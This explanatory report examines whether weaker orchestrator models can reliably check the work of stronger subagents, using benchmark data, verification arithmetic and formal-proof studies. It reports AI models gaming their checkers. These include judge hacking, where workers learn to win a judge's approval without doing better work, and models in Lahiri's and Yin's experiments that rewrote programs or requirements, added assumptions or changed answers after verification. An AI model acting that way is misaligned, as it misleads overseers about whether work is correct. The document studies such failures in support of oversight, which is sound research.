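# Can an orchestrating model reliably check work from subagents more capable than itself?

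## What is a weaker orchestrator, and how do such systems perform?

An orchestrator is a language model that divides a task into parts, assigns them to other models, called subagents or workers, and decides whether to accept what they return. Developers use orchestrators for long jobs, such as repairing a large code base or answering a question that requires evidence from twenty web pages. They do this because a single model tends to do worse as the record of its own work grows, and because models differ greatly in their strengths and cost.

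The orchestrator need not be the best model in the system. Some developers put a small, cheap model in charge of larger ones. In other systems, the orchestrator is as able as its workers but has not opened the files they read or run the programs they ran. In both cases, it has to decide whether work is correct when it lacked the ability or the information to do that work itself. Whatever makes that decision (a model, a program or a person) is the checker, and a language model in that role is a judge.

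### One task, from assignment to acceptance

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prints every decision its orchestrator made on one question from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require web search, file reading and image viewing. The task was to count how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" in a 2015 Metropolitan Museum of Art exhibition, titled after that year's zodiac animal, have a visible hand. The correct answer is 11. Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model from Google, was both the orchestrator and the worker.

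The orchestrator in this system can only delegate or finish. It cannot search the web or look at a picture. For each delegation, it writes an instruction, selects background information for the worker, and picks the worker's tools and model. The worker takes up to 50 steps, then returns a result and a status (done, partial or blocked). Another model condenses the worker's log into five to ten bullet points. The orchestrator reads the report and the bullet points, then either delegates again or finishes.

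The orchestrator's first assignment named the exhibition correctly ("Celebrating the Year of the Ram") but added incorrect museum catalogue numbers from the model's prior knowledge. The worker reported that the numbers belonged to unrelated works, so the orchestrator dropped them and told the next worker to avoid them. Later workers found the right set, twelve jade figures from the Qing dynasty, but didn't return a count, and the orchestrator kept retrying with tighter instructions. The fifth worker ran out of time, though its log contained one useful finding, that the snake's hands are inside its sleeves. By the seventh attempt, the orchestrator had settled on 11 as the likely answer. It sent three more workers to check whether any other animal's hands were hidden, and accepted 11 on the tenth attempt.

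The orchestrator had weaker grounds for accepting that result than it appears. Attempts were capped at ten, so it could not retry again. It never saw the figures, and its stated reasons were partly an inference that the other eleven must each have a visible hand because each holds an object. The system's instructions for GAIA also tell the orchestrator to trust a result that looks correct and "was verified", but only a worker can verify anything. The instructions for coding tasks are stricter and require the orchestrator to check whether the worker tested every requirement, including edge cases, but it still has to rely on the worker's account of its own testing.

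### Two ways of being outmatched

The capability gap is the difference between the worker's and the checker's ability to do the task. Such a gap can arise because the orchestrator is the weaker model in general. Ruan and colleagues also ran their system with Qwen3-8B orchestrating Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3-8B is an open model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Such a model may fail to follow the worker's reasoning even when it has the worker's full log and all of the worker's tools.

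In the museum example, the orchestrator and the worker were the same model, and the gap came from their different roles. The orchestrator had no search tool or image viewer, and it received only a digest of what the worker had seen. A worker may also have specialist training that the orchestrator lacks, as when a general model hands a proof to one trained on mathematics. Such gaps are common because developers create them on purpose. For example, they give the orchestrator a digest because rereading long transcripts costs money and leaves less room for other information it has to track.

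Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, describe a commercial system sold by their employer, Writer. A subagent reads in its own workspace and returns a summary of at most 8 kilobytes, perhaps 1,300 words. The citations go into a separate record that the orchestrating model does not read. This saves money, but it means the orchestrator cannot check the citations, as a sceptical reader would do first. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, use one model for every role, so the orchestrator and worker have the same general ability. On short-answer questions, however, the orchestrator sees only a numbered list of steps that a summariser has extracted from the worker's reasoning. Meng and Zhang acknowledge that this summary can omit detail. *SwarmBench*, a benchmark for orchestrators by Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), bars the orchestrator from using tools and hides part of the task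 from it.

The two gaps need different fixes. More evidence, such as the full log, the cited pages or a rerun of the tests, can close a gap of position, but it helps much less when the model cannot follow that evidence.

Wrong results also differ in how they arise. A worker that misreads a catalogue entry makes an honest mistake, which may be glaring because nothing has fitted it to the checker. But if training rewarded the worker whenever a judge approved its output, it reinforced the errors that the judge missed, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that this judge misses. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Learning to win a judge's approval without doing the task better is called judge hacking, and *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants in a simulated phone environment, reports it as a problem in building automatic verifiers. A checker's record against honest mistakes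 therefore may not carry over to results shaped to get past it.

### What "reliable" has to specify

Three rates describe how a checker performs on a batch of worker results when it is known which are correct. The error detection rate, which statisticians call the true negative rate, is the share of wrong results that the checker rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong results that it accepts, or one minus the error detection rate. The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct results that it accepts. Any one of these rates alone is not enough to judge a checker, because a checker that rejects everything has a perfect error detection rate but is useless.

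What a user mostly cares about is how often an accepted result is right, and that depends on the worker as well. Write *p* for the share of the worker's results that are correct, *a* for the correct acceptance rate and *f* for the false acceptance rate. Then

share of accepted results that are correct = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A hypothetical checker accepts 95% of correct results and catches half of the wrong ones. If the worker is right 90% of the time, 94.5% of the accepted results are correct. If the worker is right half the time, about 66% are. The first figure is high mostly because the worker is usually right, since accepting every result unchecked would already give 90%.

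Orchestrated tasks also have many parts. Suppose a job has ten parts, an error in any one of them spoils the whole job, and each accepted part independently has a 94.5% chance of being right. The whole job then comes out right about 57% of the time. To raise that to 95% with the better worker, the checker would have to catch roughly 96% of the errors instead of half.

These rates also depend on the kind of task. A model that can run a program's tests may catch nearly every failure the tests cover but accept a flawed legal memo. The claim that an orchestrator reliably checks its workers is therefore testable only if it specifies the tasks, the workers and the maximum acceptable rate of false acceptances.

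### Why developers put a small model in charge

The main reason to use a weaker orchestrator is to save money. An orchestrator runs on every turn of a job, so its price adds up, and a good one calls expensive models only when they are worth the price. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a project led from NVIDIA, used reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for good attempts) to train Qwen3-8B as an orchestrator, named Orchestrator-8B. It directs search tools, a code interpreter, specialist models for mathematics and code, and large general models including GPT-5. During training, only attempts with a correct final answer earned a reward, and its size depended on the attempt's cost, the time it took and how well the choice of tools fitted the user's stated preferences.

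They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard expert questions), FRAMES (questions whose answers draw on several sources) and τ²-Bench (tasks that require calling software functions in the right order). All the models below had basic tools such as search. Scores are percentages, and costs are US cents per question, averaged over HLE and FRAMES.

| Model in charge | Could call other models? | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
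|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 | no | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Orchestrator-8B | yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-5, one of the strongest models of 2025, at less than a third of the cost. This result is strong evidence in favor of small orchestrators.

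This is much weaker evidence about checking. The untrained Qwen3-8B's HLE score rose from 4.7 to 30.6 once it could call other models, but Su and colleagues found that it relied heavily on GPT-5. A program that forwarded every question to GPT-5 and returned the reply unread might do about as well. When GPT-5 itself was the orchestrator, it scored 14 points lower on HLE than it did working alone, because it passed most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 is the stronger of the two, which suggests that an orchestrator may be able to check its subagents' work and still not do so.

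In its developer guide *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, NVIDIA recommends picking the smallest model that suits the job and reports that 552 synthetic problems were enough training data. It also argues that small models make good supervisors because excess knowledge does not burden them, but none of the published comparisons tests that idea. NVIDIA reports accuracy, cost and speed, but not how often Orchestrator-8B rejects a wrong answer.

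### What happens to the score when the orchestrator is weaker

Ruan and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they kept Gemini 3 Flash as the worker and changed the orchestrator. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set. The numbers of solved tasks below are calculated from their percentages.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
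| Gemini 3 Flash alone, in a simple loop | 49.09% | 81 | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B directing it | 56.97% | 94 | $0.36 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B directing it | 68.48% | 113 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash directing it | 80.00% | 132 | $0.79 |

The evidence looks solid that the orchestrator matters a lot and that orchestration is partly a learnable skill. With the worker unchanged, replacing the small orchestrator with Gemini 3 Flash led to 38 more solved tasks. Learning from about 2,000 recorded examples of Gemini 3 Flash directing other models gave the small model half of that gain.

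The claim that even an untrained 8B orchestrator improves on its worker is shakier. A lead of 13 tasks in 165 is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent samples, so it could be due to luck. The baseline is also weak, because it uses ReAct, a simple loop that alternates reasoning with actions. The same Gemini 3 Flash working alone in OpenHands, a fuller software framework for agents, scored 66.06%, nine points above the system with the untrained Qwen3-8B and only four tasks behind the fine-tuned one. The small orchestrator also cost five times as much as the simple loop, and after fine-tuning it saved 11 cents a task compared with using Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator.

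The evidence conflicts on whether a weak orchestrator benefits from better workers. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the orchestrator on the GAIA benchmark and varied the size of its workers. When the orchestrator reasoned step by step, the system scored 23.0% with workers of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0% with 8 billion and 23.6% with 32 billion. The researchers conclude that the orchestrator is the bottleneck. However, their workers had narrow jobs (searching the web, running code or reading a file), which left stronger workers little room to do better. When the orchestrator's reasoning was switched off, scores rose with worker size, from 7.9% to 13.3% across the same range.

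*Gaia2* reports a contrasting result. It tested the lighter Llama 4 Maverick and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet in every combination of orchestrator and worker. All-Llama teams solved 8.5% of the scenarios and all-Claude teams solved 29.3%. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which mixed team scored 16.2% and which scored 18.3%. In either case, strong workers roughly doubled the weak orchestrator's score, but the team still finished at least 11 points below the all-Claude team. This is speculative, but the two studies would be consistent if stronger workers help only when the orchestrator delegates tasks large enough to need them.

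Gao and colleagues mostly studied strong models directing weaker ones. They tested ten models as orchestrators of the same six mostly smaller workers, on 400 problems from eight kinds of task. They describe one orchestrator, Qwen3-30b-a3b, as limited by its scale, and its team averaged 25.15, compared with 50.49 for the best team, led by GPT-5.4. One of the workers, GPT-5-mini, averaged 24.41 alone but beat the Qwen-led team on five of the eight tasks, including long-text generation (33.43 against 26.93) and a file-download task (45.66 against 21.70).

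They also had a judge model grade the orchestrators on splitting up the task, creating and instructing subagents, and combining the subagents' results. Combining consistently received the lowest grades, especially for weaker orchestrators. This may reflect difficulty checking subagents' work, because an orchestrator has to detect wrong or conflicting results when it combines them. The judge's grades correlated with a human annotator's at between 0.68 and 0.80, which shows that the two ranked the runs similarly, but the correlation would be the same if the judge marked combining more harshly than the other skills. The combining grade also covers thoroughness and coherence as well as catching errors.

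Writer also reports a steep drop between models. On tasks that required spawning subagents and merging their results, Ali and colleagues report completion rates of 0.86 for Writer's own Palmyra X6, 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.70 for Gemini 3.1, 0.58 for GLM 5.1, 0.45 for Gemini Flash 3.5 and 0.42 for Qwen 3.6. They advise switching delegation off for models below a certain level. The ordering of the models is more trustworthy than the exact rates, because Writer sells the system it tested, used models to score the results, and ran only 22 tasks across nine areas in the whole evaluation.

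### Why these scores cannot grade the checking

Every figure above is a score for a whole system. It reflects how well the orchestrator split the task, which subagents it chose, what it told them, how good their work was, and whether it accepted the right results. An orchestrator that plans well but accepts everything could therefore get the same 57% as one that plans poorly but catches every error.

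The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B made 56% more attempts than the untrained version. It may have learned to recognise inadequate results and send them back, or it may only have learned to keep trying, which could also have produced more right answers. The accuracy figure is consistent with both explanations. Another result hints that selection matters. When Gemini 3 Flash tried each GAIA task three times in the simple loop, at least one try succeeded on 66.06% of tasks. A perfect checker choosing among those three unguided tries would therefore have beaten the untrained orchestrator, which could plan and had up to ten attempts.

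Meng and Zhang's baselines come closer to isolating the effect of choosing between answers. On 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they generated several answers per question and picked one in two ways, by majority vote and by a judge that read a summary of each answer's reasoning. The judge was the same model that had written the answers. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, replacing the vote with the judge raised accuracy from 65.3% to 74.7%. With Gemma 4 31B, it lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 37.3%, below the 42.7% that Gemma scored with a single answer. The sample is small, but the planning was the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from how the answer was picked. Measuring a weaker checker likewise requires fixing a set of the stronger model's results, establishing which are wrong, and counting how many of those the weaker model rejects.

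## When is checking a result easier than producing it?

A weak checker can be reliable when checking takes less skill than the work did. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand can mean trying the primes in order until the 23rd, 83, divides it evenly, but checking the answer "83 × 97" takes one multiplication. The difference grows with size. No publicly known method can factor a 600-digit product of two large primes on existing computers in a practical amount of time, but a phone can multiply the two primes in a fraction of a second.

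A Sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Solving a hard one may take an hour, but checking a solution only requires confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. A checker that ignored the clues would accept any valid grid, even the solution to a different puzzle.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the harder example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups of 300. But if a worker returns 300 names, a simple program can check all 44,850 pairs. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether programs can also solve all of these problems quickly.

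When an answer is hard to check on its own, the worker can sometimes supply a certificate, which is extra material that lets a simple procedure confirm the result. Suppose a workshop makes *x* tables and *y* chairs, and earns 3 per table and 2 per chair. Its wood limits it to *x* + *y* ≤ 4, and its labour to 2*x* + *y* ≤ 7. A worker reports that the best plan is three tables and one chair, which earns 11. The checker can easily confirm that this plan meets both limits, but not that no other plan earns more. The worker's certificate is an instruction to add the two limits together, which gives 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11. The left side is what the workshop earns, so no plan can earn more than 11.

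The hint is a dual certificate, a list of non-negative multipliers, one for each limit, chosen so that the weighted limits add up to a ceiling on earnings. Finding the right multipliers means solving a second optimisation problem, while checking them takes only arithmetic. For linear problems like this one, a theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is a best plan.

### Where the advantage disappears

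Much of what orchestrators delegate has no such certificate. One common difficulty is confirming that the worker missed nothing. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a system that had to find every value of *a* for which a certain function has a maximum of 3. The system proposed *a* = 2. The verifier substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked and accepted the answer, but the correct values were 0 and 2. Substitution can confirm the proposed values, but the user also needed to know whether any were missing.

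Testing more values does not reliably fix this. In a run of 20 problems where Yin's verifier tested sample points, all three false passes involved a missing value or a gap outside the sample. Yin's remedy was to have algebra software compute the full set of solutions and compare it with the answer. That works, but the checker is then solving the problem itself, and no equivalent software exists for "find every security flaw in this code base". Likewise, in the Facebook problem, a group of 300 mutual friends is easy to confirm, but there is no known general way to give a short, easily checked proof that a network has no such group.

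It can also be much harder to show that no better answer exists than to check that an answer works. The speed of matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers, depends on an exponent that mathematicians have been lowering since the late 1960s. In October 2026 OpenAI brought it down to 2.25. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he would have treated about 35 days without an improvement as a hint that 2.25 was optimal, but had not considered that someone might prove it. OpenAI proved it in November. A checker in October could have confirmed the new method's speed by examining that method alone, whereas the November proof had to cover every possible method.

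Long arguments are also difficult to check because a single error anywhere can ruin them. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing theory. They retracted it after Paata Ivanishvili found an apparently fatal flaw in Lemma 5.3, as Aaronson records in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. A reader who had checked everything except that lemma would have found nothing wrong. A partial check of a research report can miss an error in the same way. If one of the report's 200 claims is false, a checker that verifies 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Citations make each claim easier to check, but they don't reduce the number of claims. Randomised checks can do far better on specially encoded proofs, but workers don't write research reports in that form.

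### What tests, types and proofs establish

Software checks vary widely in strength. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a function that should add 1 to every number in a list and return the average. A programmer mistakenly adds 1 to the total instead. For a list of *n* numbers with sum *S*, the function should return (*S* + *n*)/*n* but returns (*S* + 1)/*n*.

A test runs the program on a chosen input. If the tester chooses the list [4], both versions return 5 and the bug goes unnoticed. With [0, 0], the correct version returns 1 and the faulty one returns ½. Tests therefore show only how a program behaves on the inputs tried. Yin points out that most problems in HumanEval, a popular set of 164 small programming tasks, have only three to five test assertions.

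A type checker covers every input, but it only confirms that the program handles the right kinds of data. Both versions of the averaging function take a list of numbers and return a number, so both pass. Type checkers still catch some errors that tests miss. In one of Yin's coding experiments, a type checker flagged a faulty solution that had passed its tests, and the model fixed it in one round.

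A proof can establish what a program does on every input. Lahiri uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to state the requirement that the result equal *S*/*n* + 1 for every non-empty list. The proof needs two facts, that adding 1 to each of *n* numbers raises their sum by *n* and that (*S* + *n*)/*n* equals *S*/*n* + 1. Dafny checks both and confirms that the program meets the requirement for all of the infinitely many possible lists. Dafny may fail to find a proof even when a program is correct, so to show that the faulty version is wrong, Lahiri's method requires a separate proof that it breaks the requirement on a particular input, such as [0, 0].

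Proof assistants such as Lean do the same for mathematics. The user writes a statement in a formal language and supplies a proof, which the software expands into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If they all do, the statement follows from Lean's axioms. The user should also check that the proof uses no extra axioms, and Lean can list the ones it uses.

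The kernel can check a proof without any insight into why it works, and so can people. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser then asked him for the intuition behind the proof, he could not give any.

This is very useful to a weak checker because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof, even one found by a method far beyond the checker's ability. Models checking ordinary written proofs lack this protection, and benchmarks such as Hard2Verify measure how often they miss errors.

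### Two proofs their readers could not have found

The strongest examples come from late 2026. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* on/off switches so that a list of rules, each involving three switches, is satisfied. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but there are 2ⁿ settings to search. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*). On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm whose running time, for *m* rules, is at most

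(*n* + *m*)^O(1) · 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

The O(·) notation hides constant factors. As *n* grows, the second exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* and eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*, which refutes the hypothesis.

Two days later, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was dead. OpenAI had supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. The original proof was hard for people to check, though bad writing does not stop Lean's kernel from checking a formal proof. 许 (2026) reported in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable.

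The other example is the conjecture that Keller and Klein had tried to prove. The conjecture is that if a polynomial in yes-or-no variables has low degree, takes values between 0 and 1, and is not almost constant, then at least one variable has a substantial influence on its value. This implies that an ordinary computer can efficiently imitate a quantum one on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof, which the company announced in early November 2026.

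Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood its proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). He believed the proof anyway because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it. With help from Anthropic's public models, four of those experts wrote *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) to explain the proof to other researchers.

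In neither case did people rely on a kernel alone, since experts also read the proofs or wrote simpler ones. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes closer to that. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that it runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need about 200 days to finish it.

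*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that only some of the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released on October 6 had Lean certificates. One of the 372, a partial result on the Hodge conjecture, was later retracted because of a sign error, according to *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026).

### The specification gap

A proof assistant's kernel confirms that a formal statement is true, but it can't confirm that the statement matches what people meant, so someone still has to check that. The possible mismatch between the formal statement and the intended meaning is called the specification gap.

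Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, examined this gap for the 3-SAT result within a day. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he takes no position on whether the proof is correct. He finds that the statement Lean checked correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound that would still be enough to refute the hypothesis. Checking the statement is much less work than reading the proof, but it requires knowing what the hypothesis says.

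Szeider also calculated that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it is no faster than trying every setting on any input a computer could store. Suppose an orchestrator wants a faster way to schedule deliveries and asks for "an algorithm whose running time is less than exponential". It could receive this one with a flawless proof, check every step correctly, and still save no time because it had asked for the wrong thing.

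Everyday specifications can be much looser than that. In the set of programs Lahiri used, the formal specification for a function called "encrypt" requires only that the output be as long as the input, so a function that returned the message unencrypted would satisfy it.

Yin argues that verification tends to fail because of what the verdict is based on, not because the checker judges wrongly. Yin built a system in which a language model split mathematics problems into parts and solved them, algebra software checked the parts, and the model combined the results. The checking software passed all 42 of its unit tests, but the full system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs. The same model working alone solved all 20 every time. In some cases the model gave the software the wrong subproblem. In others, it changed the answer after the check, or wrote the condition that the software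 was supposed to verify. Every failure Yin catalogued fit this pattern.

That finding is plausible but narrower than it sounds. Algebra software rarely makes mistakes, so the mistakes were likely to be elsewhere, whereas a language model acting as judge would add its own errors. Yin also used only one family of models and designed most of the tests. A more encouraging result came from 20 fictional medical cases, half textbook and half harder. A simple rule that looked for missing information, such as absent laboratory results, flagged all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked correct, with no false alarms after calibration. The rule contained very little medical knowledge, but it worked because it relied on facts in the case file that the model under test had not written.

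### When a model has to write the specification

Lahiri's experiment gives the best available numbers on how much the model's ability matters here. It used 206 short Python programs, half correct and half faulty, each with a formal requirement. A language model translated each program into Dafny, along with the Python library functions the program used and any restrictions on its inputs. The model had to finalize this translation before it saw the requirement, so that it could not tailor the translation to make the proof easier. It then searched for a proof, and automatic checks rejected any attempt that changed the translation.

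With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, the system reached a verdict on 128 programs and abstained on the rest. It was right on 118, which gives 92% precision (the share of verdicts that were right) and 57% recall (the share of all programs it judged correctly). The table below counts only acceptances, meaning programs the system proved correct. The percentages are calculated from Lahiri's counts.

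| Checker | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | 5% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 37% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 12% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 2% | 85% |
| Model judging without a proof | 46% | 2% | 96% |
| Model with Dafny but no safeguards | 98% | 98% | 50% |

The weaker models failed in different ways. GPT-5-mini "proved" 38 of the 103 faulty programs correct, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely produced a usable translation. If these rates carried over to a worker that is right 90% of the time, only 93% of the results GPT-5-mini approved would be correct, and it would reject almost half of the worker's correct results. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 99% of the approved results would be correct.

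The last row shows that without the safeguards, the model "proved" almost everything, correct or not. Dafny checked the false proofs correctly, but the model had changed the problem they were meant to solve. In 57% of them the model had rewritten the program, in 35% it had restated the requirement using functions it invented, and in 8% it had added an explicit assumption.

Even with the safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted five programs labelled faulty. One label was wrong, because the program failed only on inputs that its description ruled out. In three other cases, the model had excluded the inputs that triggered the bug, for example by allowing only whole numbers. The fifth program should have returned the largest number in a list but returned that number plus 1. The model had to define "largest" for Dafny, and it copied the definition from the faulty program, including the extra 1. Dafny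 then correctly proved that the program matched that definition.

The plain judge accepted only two faulty programs, fewer than the proof system did, though a difference of three in 103 could easily be luck. It also rejected 56 of the 103 correct programs. On these programs, proofs let the checker accept more correct work and left a record that others could inspect, but they did not reduce false acceptances.

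The drop between models is strong evidence that a weak orchestrator does not become as reliable as a verifier just by using one. It is less clear which skill the weaker models lacked, because each model did the translation, the input restrictions and the proof search. The test was also easier than an orchestrator's job in that the programs had a median length of seven lines and the formal requirements were provided. An orchestrator would usually have to write those requirements itself.

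An orchestrator could leave the proof search to a stronger worker, since Lean or Dafny can check the result. It should be much warier of letting that worker write the specification, because the worker would then set the standard for judging its own work. It would be safer to take the requirement from the user where possible, settle it before the work begins, and test it on a few results known to be bad. Testing the "encrypt" requirement on an unencrypted message would have shown immediately that it was inadequate. Neither Yin nor Lahiri tested whether a small orchestrator can write a good requirement for work it could not do itself.

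## How often does a weaker model catch a stronger model's errors?

When no test or certificate can settle whether a result is right, the checker has to read the work and judge it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models do this by having 15 of them check one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions testing reasoning in ordinary language.

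Each of the 15 models first attempted every problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues measured a model's ability by the share of its attempts that were right, and a problem's easiness by the average of that share across all the models. Every model then checked a sample of answers from every model, including itself, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible. The checker saw the problem and the worked solution but no reference answer. It wrote out its reasoning, then judged the solution correct or incorrect. Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, even if its reasoning was bad.

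### Stronger workers make errors that are harder to catch

The most important result for orchestrators is that Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open Qwen model in the main experiment, rejected only 17% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. It rejected 68% of those written by the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-32B has fewer parameters than Qwen2.5-72B, but it is newer and better at mathematics. It solved about 60% of one band of hard problems, while Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%.

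A strong model's errors could be harder to catch because it only fails on harder problems. To control for this, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and compared one wrong answer per model on each. The 68% and 17% come from just two of 225 pairings in mathematics, but detection fell as workers got stronger for nearly every checker and in all three subject areas. The correct acceptance rate rose towards 100%, and checkers approved most of what the strongest workers wrote, often even when it was wrong.

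In one example problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 of the 36 combinations) or both pick 2 (one combination), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the combinations with an odd sum and gave the probability of an even sum as 1. Qwen2.5-72B flagged the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution.

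GPT-4o made a different mistake on the same problem: it overlooked the case where both people pick 2. The rest of its reasoning followed logically and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated the mistake in its explanation. Its other verdict showed that it could solve the problem, but here it followed GPT-4o's reasoning instead of working out the answer itself.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether this was typical by having GPT-4.1-mini search wrong solutions for surface errors, meaning self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. It found them less often in solutions from stronger workers, which supports the explanation, although it may have missed some.

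In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) read flawed proofs that the open model gpt-oss-120B had accepted and found two related mistakes in its checking. Sometimes the model restated the faulty step as if that confirmed it. At other times it invented the missing part of the argument and approved the proof as though that part had been there. The second mistake takes some mathematical skill, so a more capable checker won't necessarily avoid it.

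### The checker's own ability helps, up to a point

Checkers recognised correct solutions more often on easy problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many errors they caught. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to checkers solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, a method that fails when the checker's own answer is wrong.

In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags match again with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour Alice gave him. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, solved this correctly. GPT-4o, as the checker, also found that two of the six balls would work, but it gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution. When GPT-4o rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39% of its verdicts contained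 a mistake in its own working.

Better problem-solvers were generally better checkers. Zhou and colleagues measured checking by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught. Random guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the checker's problem-solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off on hard mathematics problems. In the difficulty band where Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even the best of these models could not solve such problems reliably enough to check them.

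Some checkers did worse than chance on hard logic questions with three options. A checker that always picked a wrong option and accepted only answers matching its own would reject every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. On very easy problems, the ability to solve them no longer explained how well models checked answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B solved nearly all of these problems but differed by about 10 points as checkers.

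Two remedies did not stop detection rates from falling as workers got stronger. One was to use reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in this mode. Both caught more errors on easier problems, and their detection rates still fell, though apparently less steeply. The other remedy was to instruct the checker to solve the problem before reading the solution. Qwen2.5-72B's detection rate still fell with this instruction.

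### How much an acceptance should raise confidence

Suppose a worker returns 1,000 results, of which 800 are correct, and the checker accepts 95% of the correct ones, or 760. With a detection rate of 0.68, it also accepts 64 wrong results, so about 92% of the accepted results are correct. With a detection rate of 0.17, it accepts 166 wrong results, so about 82% of the accepted results are correct, only about two percentage points more than before checking.

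A rejection also becomes weaker evidence of an error. At a detection rate of 0.17, the checker rejects 74 results, 40 of which are correct, so an orchestrator that sends back every rejected result would have more correct results redone than incorrect ones.

The earlier formula for accepted results is easier to read in odds, the chance that a result is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. With *p* and *a* still standing for the share of correct results and the correct acceptance rate, and *d* for the error detection rate,

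odds after acceptance = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *a* / (1 − *d*).

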